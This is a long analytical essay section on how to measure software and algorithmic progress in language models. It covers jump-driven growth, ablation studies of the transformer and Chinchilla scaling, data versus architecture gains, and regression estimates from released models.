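Analysts have tried several workarounds. The working paper on ideas studies listed US companies and includes only decades in which a firm's growth was positive. As a check, it replaces any growth rate below 1% with 1%, which increases the sample followed over three decades from 469 firms to 986. The measured fall in research productivity changes only from 11.1% to 10.3% a year. Most of the arbitrariness averages out across hundreds of firms, but for a single technology, the choice between a floor of 1% and one of 0.1%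 could determine the result.

Dropping flat periods can also remove the evidence that research affects progress. Suppose doubling research effort doubles the chance of a discovery in a given month but leaves the size of each discovery unchanged. If the analyst keeps only the months with a discovery, growth is the same at every level of effort and the estimate of λ is zero. Lengthening the periods until each contains some progress avoids this, but Erdil and colleagues call it unprincipled. It also conflicts with the method, which requires periods short enough that research input hardly changes.

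### Why a good fit to the cumulative curve is weak evidence

Analysts can avoid logarithms of zero by fitting a curve to ln A itself instead of to its growth rate. The fit usually looks much better, but this is weak evidence that the model is right, because each value of ln A is the sum of all the increments before it. A jump in year 5 therefore raises every later point, and an analyst who treats the points as independent counts the same jump again at each one.

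In the ten-year example with a jump in year 5, a straight line fitted to the eleven year-end values of ln A, including the starting value, explains 92% of their variation. Its slope is 0.61 a year, with an apparent standard error of 0.06. But growth was 0.3 in nine of the years and 2.6 in the other, and the line's constant growth rate explains none of that difference. Averaging the ten yearly increments instead gives 0.53 with a standard error of 0.23, so fitting the cumulative curve makes the growth estimate look nearly four times as precise.

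A more flexible curve would fit even better. It could flatten after an early jump or steepen before a late one, and the fitted β would change to accommodate the jump. A fairer test is to fit the model to the first part of a record and check whether it predicts the increments in the rest. A record with one jump provides only one such test of whether the model can predict jumps.

### Does research effort buy jumps?

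A serious objection to treating jumps as noise is that a field that doubles its research effort might find large innovations twice as often. In that case a jump is part of the return on research, and the analyst should not remove it from the record or reduce its weight. The naive estimate of 3.8 could then be closer to the truth than the 2.2 obtained by leaving the jump out.

Erdil and colleagues offer a way to model this. They treat research effort as the speed of a clock. Progress follows a random process that may include jumps, and more effort makes the process run faster. In a simple version, jumps arrive at an average rate of

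ν = c · I^λ

a year, where c is a constant. If λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the arrival rate, and if λ = 0, effort makes no difference. The size of each jump is random and does not depend on effort.

Even if this model is exactly right, the number of jumps limits what an analyst can learn from it. Suppose research effort grows steadily by a factor of 100 over a decade, so that ten elevenths of the total effort falls in the second half. The probability that two jumps both occur in the second half is 83% if λ = 1 and 25% if effort makes no difference. Seeing both jumps there therefore favours λ = 1 over no effect by a factor of only 3.3. If effort makes no difference, the probability that all the jumps occur in the second half drops below 5% only when there are at least five of them.

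More generally, for a Poisson process with N jumps, the standard error of λ is roughly

1 / (√N · σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of ln I across the times at which jumps arrive. Two things reduce the error: more jumps, and a wider range of research effort. As with average growth, measuring more often adds little. In the decade with 100-fold growth in effort and λ = 1, σ is about 0.9. Two jumps give a standard error of about 0.8, which is nearly useless, and it takes about 20 jumps to bring it down to 0.25. If effort merely doubles from one window to the next and stays constant within each, the same precision takes about 150 jumps.

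That covers only λ. To estimate β, the analyst must also use the same few events to find out whether jumps become rarer or smaller as A accumulates. The naive estimate doesn't require separating the two exponents, but it is also limited by the small number of jumps. In the ten-year example, if the analyst treats the jump size and background growth as known, the one observed jump gives an exact 95% Poisson interval of 0.025 to 5.6 jumps per decade, which corresponds to a range for r of 2.2 to 11.

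A defender of the smooth model can reply that small improvements provide the missing observations. If the same research process produces small and large gains, researchers could estimate λ precisely from hundreds of small ones, and the estimate would apply to jumps too. The clock model makes this assumption, because in that model more effort speeds up the whole process.

Patent data give some support to the idea that more research effort produces more discoveries. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* tracks patenting by all US firms over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research input have risen on average. The percentage rise in patents associated with a 1% rise in research input has been flat or increasing. But most patents are minor, so these findings are weak evidence of whether more effort brings major innovations at the same rate. An analyst studying a field with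 two or three jumps has to assume that more effort does bring them at the same rate.

Research input may also depend on how promising a field looks. Erdil and colleagues warn of this, and they found no suitable variable for separating this effect from the effect of research input on progress. If researchers move into a field after a breakthrough, the breakthrough happened at a low level of effort, and the estimate of λ will tend to be too low. If they move in beforehand because they can see that a breakthrough is near, the estimate will tend to be too high.

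## Controlled experiments that remove or swap innovations

A historical record shows when software efficiency rose, but not what would have happened without a particular innovation. Experiments can help because researchers can still train old designs and compare them with new ones. They can also run an ablation, which removes one component from a system to measure its contribution. Gundlach and colleagues did both and used the results to attribute shares of language models' progress from 2012 to 2023 to named innovations.

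### Small gains from single components

Gundlach and colleagues ran the ablations on a transformer built from components that are standard today. It had 3.6 million parameters, nearly 20,000 times fewer than Chinchilla. In each ablation, they replaced one component with an older alternative, retuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (the average error in predicting the next token).

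| Newer component | Older alternative | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

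Normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, and RMSNorm is a simpler way of doing it. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters, position encoding represents the order of the tokens, and an activation function transforms each unit's output. All six gains in the table are below a factor of 2. On a log scale, the two largest add up to more than the other four combined.

Even these modest gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four older components at once: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate ablation results predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. Over the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold, about a third less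 on a log scale. They suggest that components from the same period work best together. An old component therefore performs worse in a new system than it did among other old ones, and the ablation overstates what its replacement contributed.

The size of this overlap is uncertain. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7, much closer to the prediction. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found hardly any overlap when they added components to an older design, OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. In small versions with about 50 million parameters, layer normalisation gave a gain of 1.84, rotary encoding 1.87, and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention on graphics chips, 1.06. With no overlap, the combined gain would be the product of these, 3.65, and the measured gain was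 3.48. With about 110 million parameters, the product was 1.92 and the combined gain 1.80.

These results are compatible because a component's measured gain can differ depending on whether researchers add it to an old system or remove it from a finished one. An innovation therefore has no single log gain. Gundlach and colleagues shrink the log gains of the small components proportionally so that their sum matches the log gain measured for the combination.

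### How the transformer's advantage grows with compute

The switch from LSTMs to transformers behaved differently from the small components. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached with compute C:

loss = 1.9 + a · C^(−α)

The constant 1.9 is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The coefficient a sets the level of the curve, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss above 1.9 falls as compute grows. The estimated α is 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

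Small differences in α have a large effect over a wide range of compute. To match a modern transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The gain from switching to the transformer is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C^0.39, which is a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in C. The gain from the retro to the modern transformer grows by only 11% for the same increase.

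The experiments already showed the LSTM's disadvantage growing with compute. Epoch AI quotes gaps from the paper's first version of 6.3 times at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, so a measurement at only one of these scales would have given a misleading value for the other.

### The cost of the Kaplan rule

For the Chinchilla correction, Gundlach and colleagues relied on a calculation instead of an experiment. They took the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted as the truth:

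loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. They calculated the loss of a model that follows the older Kaplan rule, then the smaller amount of compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss.

With 10^23 operations, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 222 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. A balanced model reaches the same loss with about 6 billion parameters, 380 billion tokens and 1.4 × 10^22 operations, which is a 7.3-fold gain in compute. The gain falls to 3.4-fold at 10^22 operations and to almost 1 at 10^19, where the two rules nearly agree.

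This may explain why the correction came only in 2022. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it took an expensive series of large runs. The calculation assumes that developers would otherwise have kept following the Kaplan rule exactly, so it measures the inefficiency of the recommendation more than that of what every laboratory actually did.

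### Two changes account for 88% of the log gain

Putting these pieces together at the compute of leading models in 2023 gives the following division:

| Change | Factor | Log increment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |

The total is about 3,360-fold. Most of the gain in the last row comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network to process each token and account for a gain of about twofold. Gundlach and colleagues took that figure from other studies because such models are hard to test at small sizes.

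The effective number of innovations is 1/(0.72² + 0.16² + 0.12²), or about 1.8. It hardly depends on how the analyst divides the small contributions, unlike the effective number for a series of years. Splitting the last row into arbitrarily many pieces raises the effective number of innovations only from 1.79 to 1.83.

How the Chinchilla correction is counted matters more. Chinchilla scaling restored an advantage that the transformer already had in principle. Without the Kaplan rule, the switch to transformers would have been worth a factor of about 1,300 (352 × 3.7) from the start. The total gain would be the same, but one innovation would make up 88% of the log gain, and the effective number of innovations would be 1.3.

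The paper's first version reported a larger total gain for 2012 to 2023, 6,930-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues still give that figure in their abstract for ICML 2026. The first version also reported a 91% share for the two changes, but that was at the compute of leading models in 2025, where the total gain was 21,400-fold. The revision roughly halves the total for 2023 but barely changes the shares. It also widens the gap with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated from released models, which is 3.2 times the old total and 6.5 times the new one.

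### How one discovery can look like steady progress

Byrnes imagines a field that adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes nothing except the size of its models. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, software efficiency appears to have improved by 39% a year.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows each year. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to dense transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, because the mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence. A growth rate for algorithmic efficiency is defined only once the analyst specifies which old method is the reference and how quickly compute is growing.

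Suppose an analyst starts a ten-year record just after the switch to transformers, with LSTMs as the reference. Efficiency rises by 63% every year, or 132-fold in total. The ten log increments are all 0.49, so the effective number calculated from them is 10 and the usual standard error is zero. Yet no innovations occurred during the record, and all of its growth comes from rising compute budgets and one discovery made before it began.

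A smooth series is therefore poor evidence of many independent innovations, and its standard error can be even more misleading than that of a series with visible jumps. In the earlier examples, a jump inflated the variance. Here the effect of the one large event is spread evenly over the years, so it doesn't inflate the variance, and a slowdown in discovery could stay hidden until compute stopped growing.

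Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, uses the first version's figures to compare progress with growing compute and with fixed compute. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With compute fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the transformer.

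Some progress happens without larger training runs. Epoch AI points to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model released in 2025, which does much better than GPT-3 on a broad multiple-choice test with the same training compute. It estimates improvement of 2 to 5 times a year from such comparisons. It also notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before its essay even though training compute grew little. Scale dependence can't explain gains made with little growth in compute, so progress must have other sources, probably including better data.

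### Extrapolating from small models

No one has directly observed the 352-fold gain. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 operations, and the calculation for 2023 depends on the fitted curves holding to roughly 10^22. Each curve explains at least 98% of the variation, but a good fit over the tested range is weak evidence of what happens five orders of magnitude beyond it.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain for 2023 depends on the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents. When they changed the gap by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the coefficient a fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is harsher than necessary because it also shifts the curves away from losses that the experiments measured. But even the first test gives a 74-fold range, so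 the fact that the total agrees with the estimate from released models to within a factor of ten is weak support for either number.

Sanderson and colleagues provide a more direct check. In the translation tests that introduced the transformer, the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 operations and a rival system used 7.7 × 10^19, or 23 times as many. A similar comparison for the larger transformer gives a factor of 52. From this, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 50. According to Forethought, the extrapolation in the first version of the other paper gives about 91 at the compute of the original transformer, two to five times their estimate. Both comparisons use translation, which differs from general language modelling. The rival in the second was also an ensemble of several convolutional networks, which inflates the compute and provides little evidence about LSTMs. Still,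 the direct evidence suggests that the extrapolated gain may be too high.

Tuning could also change the result. Developers have spent years learning how to train transformers, but little has been published on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues searched for a good learning rate separately for each design and size, and their transformer exponent agrees with that of a careful earlier study. They also tried a two-layer LSTM, which did worse. But a single training choice had a large effect. When they switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted curve, achieving the same improvement by scaling up would take about eight times as much compute. That is about the same as the entire 7.9-fold gap they measured between the LSTM and the modern transformer at small scale.

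A better LSTM setting that helped equally at every size would lower the total gain without changing how the gain grows with scale. One that helped larger LSTMs more would also reduce the difference in exponents, making the gain depend less on scale. Researchers have missed better settings before. They long thought that stochastic gradient descent was inherently much worse than Adam for transformers, until recent work found settings that nearly closed the gap.

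The measured gains from small innovations can also change with model size. In the GPT-2 experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, two changes to attention intended for larger models were harmful at the smaller size, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, but nearly neutral at the larger size, with gains of 0.93 and 0.96. The gains from layer normalisation and rotary encoding fell from above 1.8 to about 1.4. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results show that an ablation on a small model can underestimate or overestimate an innovation's benefit at a larger size.

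Mixture-of-experts models are the most important case. Forethought cites one study that estimates an efficiency gain of 7 times at 10^22 operations and another that estimates 20 times at 10^20. Both found that the gain grows with compute. If these studies are right, the constant factor of 2 is too low, and efficiency relative to dense transformers has been growing.

### Better data and post-training

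The experiments may have missed progress that came from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that such data account for much of the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. Its architecture and training setup are almost identical to those of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, but it performs far better. Qwen3's training data were much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test, but they were also more plentiful, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge acknowledges that he is arguing from experience without detailed evidence. He proposes a cleaner test that would train old and new model designs on old and new data while holding compute fixed.

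Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran much the same experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Over the six years, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a log scale, data account for about two thirds of the combined gain.

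This is consistent with the finding that two changes in architecture and scaling dominate, because the two studies hardly overlap. GPT-2 is already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs falls outside the period that Patel and Han cover. They also searched for the best balance of parameters and tokens for every combination, which removes the Kaplan mistake from all their models. Their 3.7 is best compared with the 2.6 for "everything else" in the table above. Both studies find that improvements to the transformer since its introduction have been worth only a small factor, at least in small models.

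The studies also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues use loss on a fixed collection of text, and Byrnes points out that better training data do little for that measure. Benchmark scores improve much more with better data and are closer to what forecasters care about, but the result then depends on the benchmark. In the newer experiment, the Pile, which contains many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. A programming test might have reversed that order.

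It is unclear whether the data gain would be as large for leading models. Patel and Han expect careful selection to matter less in large models, which have capacity to spare and need so much text that strict filtering would mean repeating the same text many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until using all the data was best. On the other hand, the experiment mainly compared different selections from the public web and left out synthetic data and material written by paid experts, on which AI companies now spend heavily.

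The data gain also overlaps with the model gain. Without overlap, the gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to about 44, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave a joint gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. However, effects that add up in test scores need not multiply in compute, and each of the 49 combinations behind the 88% figure had only one training run. The 12.0 is therefore probably too high as a share of the joint gain.

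The ablations also leave out post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner. Including it might not make progress look more even. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of roughly 10 on some science and mathematics tests. That would be another jump, though it came after the period ending in 2023.

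### The effective number under other assumptions

In a broader tally of model improvements, Byrnes estimates a gain of less than about 10 times since 2018, or roughly 30% a year, excluding the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. He first guessed 3 to 5 times, but raised the figure after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the ablations had not covered, and a co-author of the paper replied that many important ones date from after mid-2023. Byrnes says he is no expert and wrote the tally quickly, so his estimate is more a useful upper guess than a measurement.

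He also checks his tally against nanochat, a small model that matched GPT-2 seven years later at 1/600 of the cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible, and other combinations would fit equally well.

The next table shows the effective number recalculated for each objection, with the other entries of the 2023 division unchanged. Where it gives a range for an added gain, the lower value comes from treating that gain as one innovation and the higher value from treating it as very many tiny ones. For mixture-of-experts models, the range covers gains from 7 to 20.

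| Assumption | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Revised division for 2023 | 1.8 |
| First version, at 2025 compute | 1.9 |
| Exponent gap 25% larger | 1.6 |
| Exponent gap 25% smaller | 2.1 |
| Mixture-of-experts gain of 7 to 20 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Other model improvements worth 10 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Additional data gain of 12 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| Smaller exponent gap, other model improvements worth 10 and data gain of 12, both in tiny steps | 5.9 |

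The data rows mix a gain in benchmark scores with gains in loss, so they show only the rough size of the effect. The last row combines several assumptions that favour even progress, and the effective number of innovations is still about six. Data gains alone could raise it to seven only if many tiny improvements in data together matched the entire 3,360-fold gain from the other sources.

Measuring the transformer's gain differently has a larger effect than most of these changes. The log-scale midpoints of the estimates that Sanderson and colleagues draw from published papers are 32-fold for the transformer, 8.8-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 5.8-fold for sparse attention, and 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation. These five gains give an effective number of 3.5. Progress looks more even with these estimates mainly because they measure the transformer's gain at 2017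 levels of compute, and larger training runs later increased that gain. The list also leaves out Chinchilla scaling, and nobody has tested whether the five gains multiply.

If innovations arrive independently at random, the relative standard error of the total log gain under the earlier rule of thumb is 75% for an effective number of 1.8, 53% for 3.5 and 41% for 5.9. Changing the exponent gap by 25% moves the total gain across a 74-fold range but the effective number only between 1.6 and 2.1, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its concentration.

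## Regressions and indices built from many released models

Training leading models repeatedly to compare methods would cost too much, so most estimates of software progress come from models that companies and universities have already released. These estimates cover full-size systems, including changes that no ablation has tested. But newer models usually combine better methods with more compute and more data, and analysts can separate the effects of the three only by making assumptions.

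### A smooth trend through 231 language models

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 language models from about 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. They could use the 231 that had a known date, size, amount of training text and score. The scores measure how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The main fit includes at most three models from any one paper, so that a single project doesn't count many times over.

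Their equation starts from the Chinchilla loss formula and lets both of its terms shrink over time:

loss = u · e^(−a·t) / N^p + v · e^(−b·t) / D^q

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, t is the time in years, and the other letters are constants to estimate. Each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by e^(a/p) and its training text by e^(b/q). Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the natural log of software efficiency grows by a/p + b/q each year.

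The preprint's estimates are p = 0.068, a = 0.004, q = 0.040 and b = 0.036. This gives a/p + b/q = 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 a year, or a halving of the required compute every 8.7 months. The headline figure, a median over resampled data, is 8.4 months. Almost all of the gain seems to come from better use of data, but that split is unreliable. Neither a nor b differs significantly from zero on its own, and Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters, although the total was much more stable.

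Ho and colleagues' preferred equation explains about 91% of the variation in scores it was not fitted to. That is weak evidence that efficiency grew smoothly, because much of the variation comes from the size of the models. The researchers also tried around 90 variants, and those in which the scaling exponents differed or changed over time explained 88% to 91%. So we can't tell from the data whether innovations multiply efficiency by a constant factor or bring gains that grow with compute.

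The well-known figure of a 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation from the fitted trend. Ho and colleagues give it for 2014 to 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues give it for 2012 to 2023. At one halving every eight months, the longer period would give a gain of about 93,000-fold. That is 28 times the total from the experiments, while 22,000 is 6.5 times that total. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

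### How large was the transformer's step?

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a factor to the equation that lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage. From data on 103 transformers and 127 other models, they estimated a reduction of 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly with compute in the fitted equation, an older design would need 7.2 times the compute to make up the difference. On a log scale, this is about 20% of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress.

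The conference version of the paper, also from 2024, has somewhat different numbers:

| Estimate | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred equation | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Halving time, several equations combined | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Interval for the combined estimate | 1.5 to 17.6 months (95%) | 1.7 to 22.5 months (90%) |
| Gain from the transformer | 7.2 | 9.6 |
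| Interval for the transformer's gain | 3.3 to 45.7 (95%) | 4.3 to 34.5 (90%) |
| Transformer's share of the log gain | 20% | 23% |
| Gain from Chinchilla scaling | 1.75 to 4 | 1.25 to 1.6 |

The Chinchilla estimate changed the most. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI said Chinchilla scaling was worth 8 to 16 months of progress, which matches a two- to fourfold gain, or one to two halvings. The smaller gain in the conference version would be worth only three to five months.

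Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain from the transformer, but the regression's estimate is 7.2-fold or 9.6-fold. Neither version makes clear where the 60-fold figure comes from. The most likely source is a comparison that both versions quote from Hernandez and Brown, in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. That comparison uses one translation test, and its result also reflects three years of other improvements.

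The regression and the experiments disagree considerably, which the figure of 60 would obscure because it is close to the gain of about 77 that the experiments imply at 2017 levels of compute. The transformer accounts for 20% of the log gain in the regression and 72% in the experiments. Most of this difference comes from the estimates of the transformer's own gain, which are 7.2 in the regression and 352 in the experiments. Replacing the regression's total of 22,000 with the experiments' total of 3,360 would raise the transformer's share only to 24%, whereas replacing 7.2 with 352 would raise it to 59%.

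### Why a smooth trend hides jumps

An equation with a constant growth rate can't show a jump, because it counts any sudden gain as part of the trend. Slow adoption of new methods also makes jumps harder to see in the data. If a 50-fold innovation spreads to another fifth of new models each year, the average log efficiency of new models rises by 0.78 a year for five years. That looks like steady progress with a halving time of 11 months, although researchers made only one discovery.

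A separate term for the transformer should help, since old and new designs appeared side by side for several years, but it allows only a fixed percentage reduction in loss. In the fitted equation, that reduction corresponds to nearly the same compute factor at every scale. The transformer's gain in the preprint is 6.6-fold at 10^22 operations and 7.2-fold at 10^25. On the experimental curves, the same thousandfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about 15.

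Later transformers also used more compute, so a regression that assumes a fixed transformer gain can count the transformer's growing advantage as general progress. Suppose the transformer is the only innovation between 2012 and 2023. Every new model uses it from the start of 2017, when it brings a 20-fold gain. The gain then grows by 60% a year as compute grows, reaching 336-fold at the start of 2023. An analyst regresses log efficiency on time and a fixed transformer effect, using equally spaced observations.

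The regression estimates are a 16-fold gain from the transformer and background progress of 35% a year. The background trend also covers the five years before 2017, when there was no progress. The transformer accounts for less than half of the fitted log gain, although it caused all of the actual gain.

The actual regression also includes parameters and data, so part of a growing advantage may instead appear as a larger benefit from scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that rising compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. The two explanations are difficult to separate because time and compute rise together in the dataset.

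The test collections may also understate the transformer's advantage. Transformers benefit more than recurrent networks from long passages of text, and Ho and colleagues did not control for the length of text each model could use. But the experimental figure of 352 is an extrapolation and may be too high. The intervals in the table extend to 34.5 and 45.7, so the regression is compatible with the 20-fold to 50-fold gain that Sanderson and colleagues estimated for 2017, but much harder to reconcile with 352.

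Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress had changed, by allowing the growth rate to differ before and after a cutoff year, for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was very pronounced only for 2017 and usually marginal for the other years. Besiroglu told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that he and his colleagues preferred the explanation that progress had been roughly constant.

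The result for 2018 is evidence against the idea that progress stopped after the transformer arrived. If it had stopped, the measured rate should have fallen after the cutoff, but it rose slightly. The test doesn't rule out that the transformer's advantage kept growing with compute, which would also keep the measured rate high. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the test has little statistical power.

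Ho and colleagues left out the transformers to see whether other designs improved at the same pace. They found a halving time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that models became less efficient, so the data for other designs are compatible with rapid progress, no progress or decline.

### Selection bias in released models

The regression assumes that all models from the same date are equally efficient, apart from any separate transformer effect. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better methods than others and take this into account when they choose how much compute and data to use. He illustrates the problem with a simpler equation that includes only data:

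ln(loss) = constant − q · ln D − b · t − q · ε

Here ε, which the analyst can't observe, measures how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of the trend for that date. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes some of the benefit of those methods to data. The estimate of q is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, b/q, is too low. If laboratories with better methods use less data, the estimated rate is too high.

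Either pattern is plausible. A laboratory with strong data engineering may have both large datasets and good algorithms, but one that already leads its competitors has less reason to pay for more data. Whitfill simulated both cases with the actual dates and dataset sizes from the study and a true rate of 45% a year. The regression estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between ε and the log of dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much laboratories differ, which he had to assume.

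To judge the real bias, he compares the regression's q of 0.04 with experimental estimates of around 0.37. If b is correct, the regression overstates progress by a factor of about nine. He presents this as a first-pass figure, and it can't all be selection bias, because selection would distort b too. His formula for the overall bias can be rearranged as

estimated rate + g = (true rate + g) · (true q / estimated q)

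where g is the growth rate of dataset size in logs. With an estimated rate of 0.90 and a true q of 0.37, the true rate is positive only if datasets grew by less than about 12% a year. They grew much faster than that in a period when compute budgets doubled roughly every six months. If datasets doubled every year, for example, selection could hide a true q of at most about 0.09 without implying that training methods had got worse.

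Much of the difference in q must therefore have other causes. Ho and colleagues think one cause is the range of model sizes in their data, because about 80% of the models with known compute are of sizes at which quite different scaling laws have similar slopes. Whitfill's broader criticism still stands. Even a moderate correlation between compute and quality can change the estimated rate severalfold, and the direction of the error is unknown. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper.

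The problem is closely related to unevenness. A laboratory that adopts a large innovation early is far ahead of the trend for a while. If the innovation works best at scale, the laboratory also has a reason to train larger models. Better methods and more compute are then correlated, which makes the rate of progress estimated with Whitfill's equation too low.

Newer studies of released models have not narrowed the range much. In his 2026 review, Ho found estimates and intervals from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess was 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines trends in the least compute needed to reach various capability levels into an estimate of 60-fold a year. This figure is unrelated to the 60-fold gain attributed to the transformer.

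Such trends can depend heavily on a few release dates. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in a month extrapolates to a 5^12-fold gain, or about 240 million times, in a year. That figure isn't credible, but the same problem affects less extreme estimates that rest on a handful of models.

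### Reasoning models as a recent jump

The introduction of reasoning models is the most likely candidate for a recent jump. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full o1 that December. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would have needed to match o1.

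The roughly tenfold gain mentioned earlier comes from the relationship between pretraining compute and scores on three tests. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MATH and Mock AIME contain mathematics problems. The gain is a log increment of 2.3. Adding it to the experimental division for 2023 as one more innovation would raise the effective number only from 1.8 to 2.6, although the two measurements use different tests.

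Ho and Berg describe reasoning models as an improvement as large as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. That fits the regression's estimate of 7 to 10 for the transformer, but not the experimental estimate of 352. Long reasoning suits science and mathematics problems with definite answers, so a broader set of tests might show a smaller gain. Gundlach and colleagues add that reasoning models cost substantially more to run, which a comparison of training compute leaves out.

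The gain may also depend on scale. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important at the size of GPT-4 and its successors. If so, the factor of ten applies to the models of 2024 and could be higher or lower for others.

### Steps in the Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader measure can show whether this jump stands out from the improvements around it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so Epoch AI can still compare models after they reach the ceiling of an individual test. In 2026, Epoch AI published a table of scores with an analysis of how long each model had held the record.

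The record rose by 35.5 points in 22 steps from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to GPT-5.5 Pro. Two of those steps, to o1-preview and o1, supplied about 12 points, or a third of the total. The effective number for all 22 steps is about 11, which makes this record much more even than the experimental division of language-model progress, where the effective number is 1.8.

But o1-preview was an early version of o1, and both relied on the same innovation. Counting them as one step reduces the effective number of steps to about 7, which raises the relative standard error of the total gain from 30% to 38% under the earlier rule of thumb.

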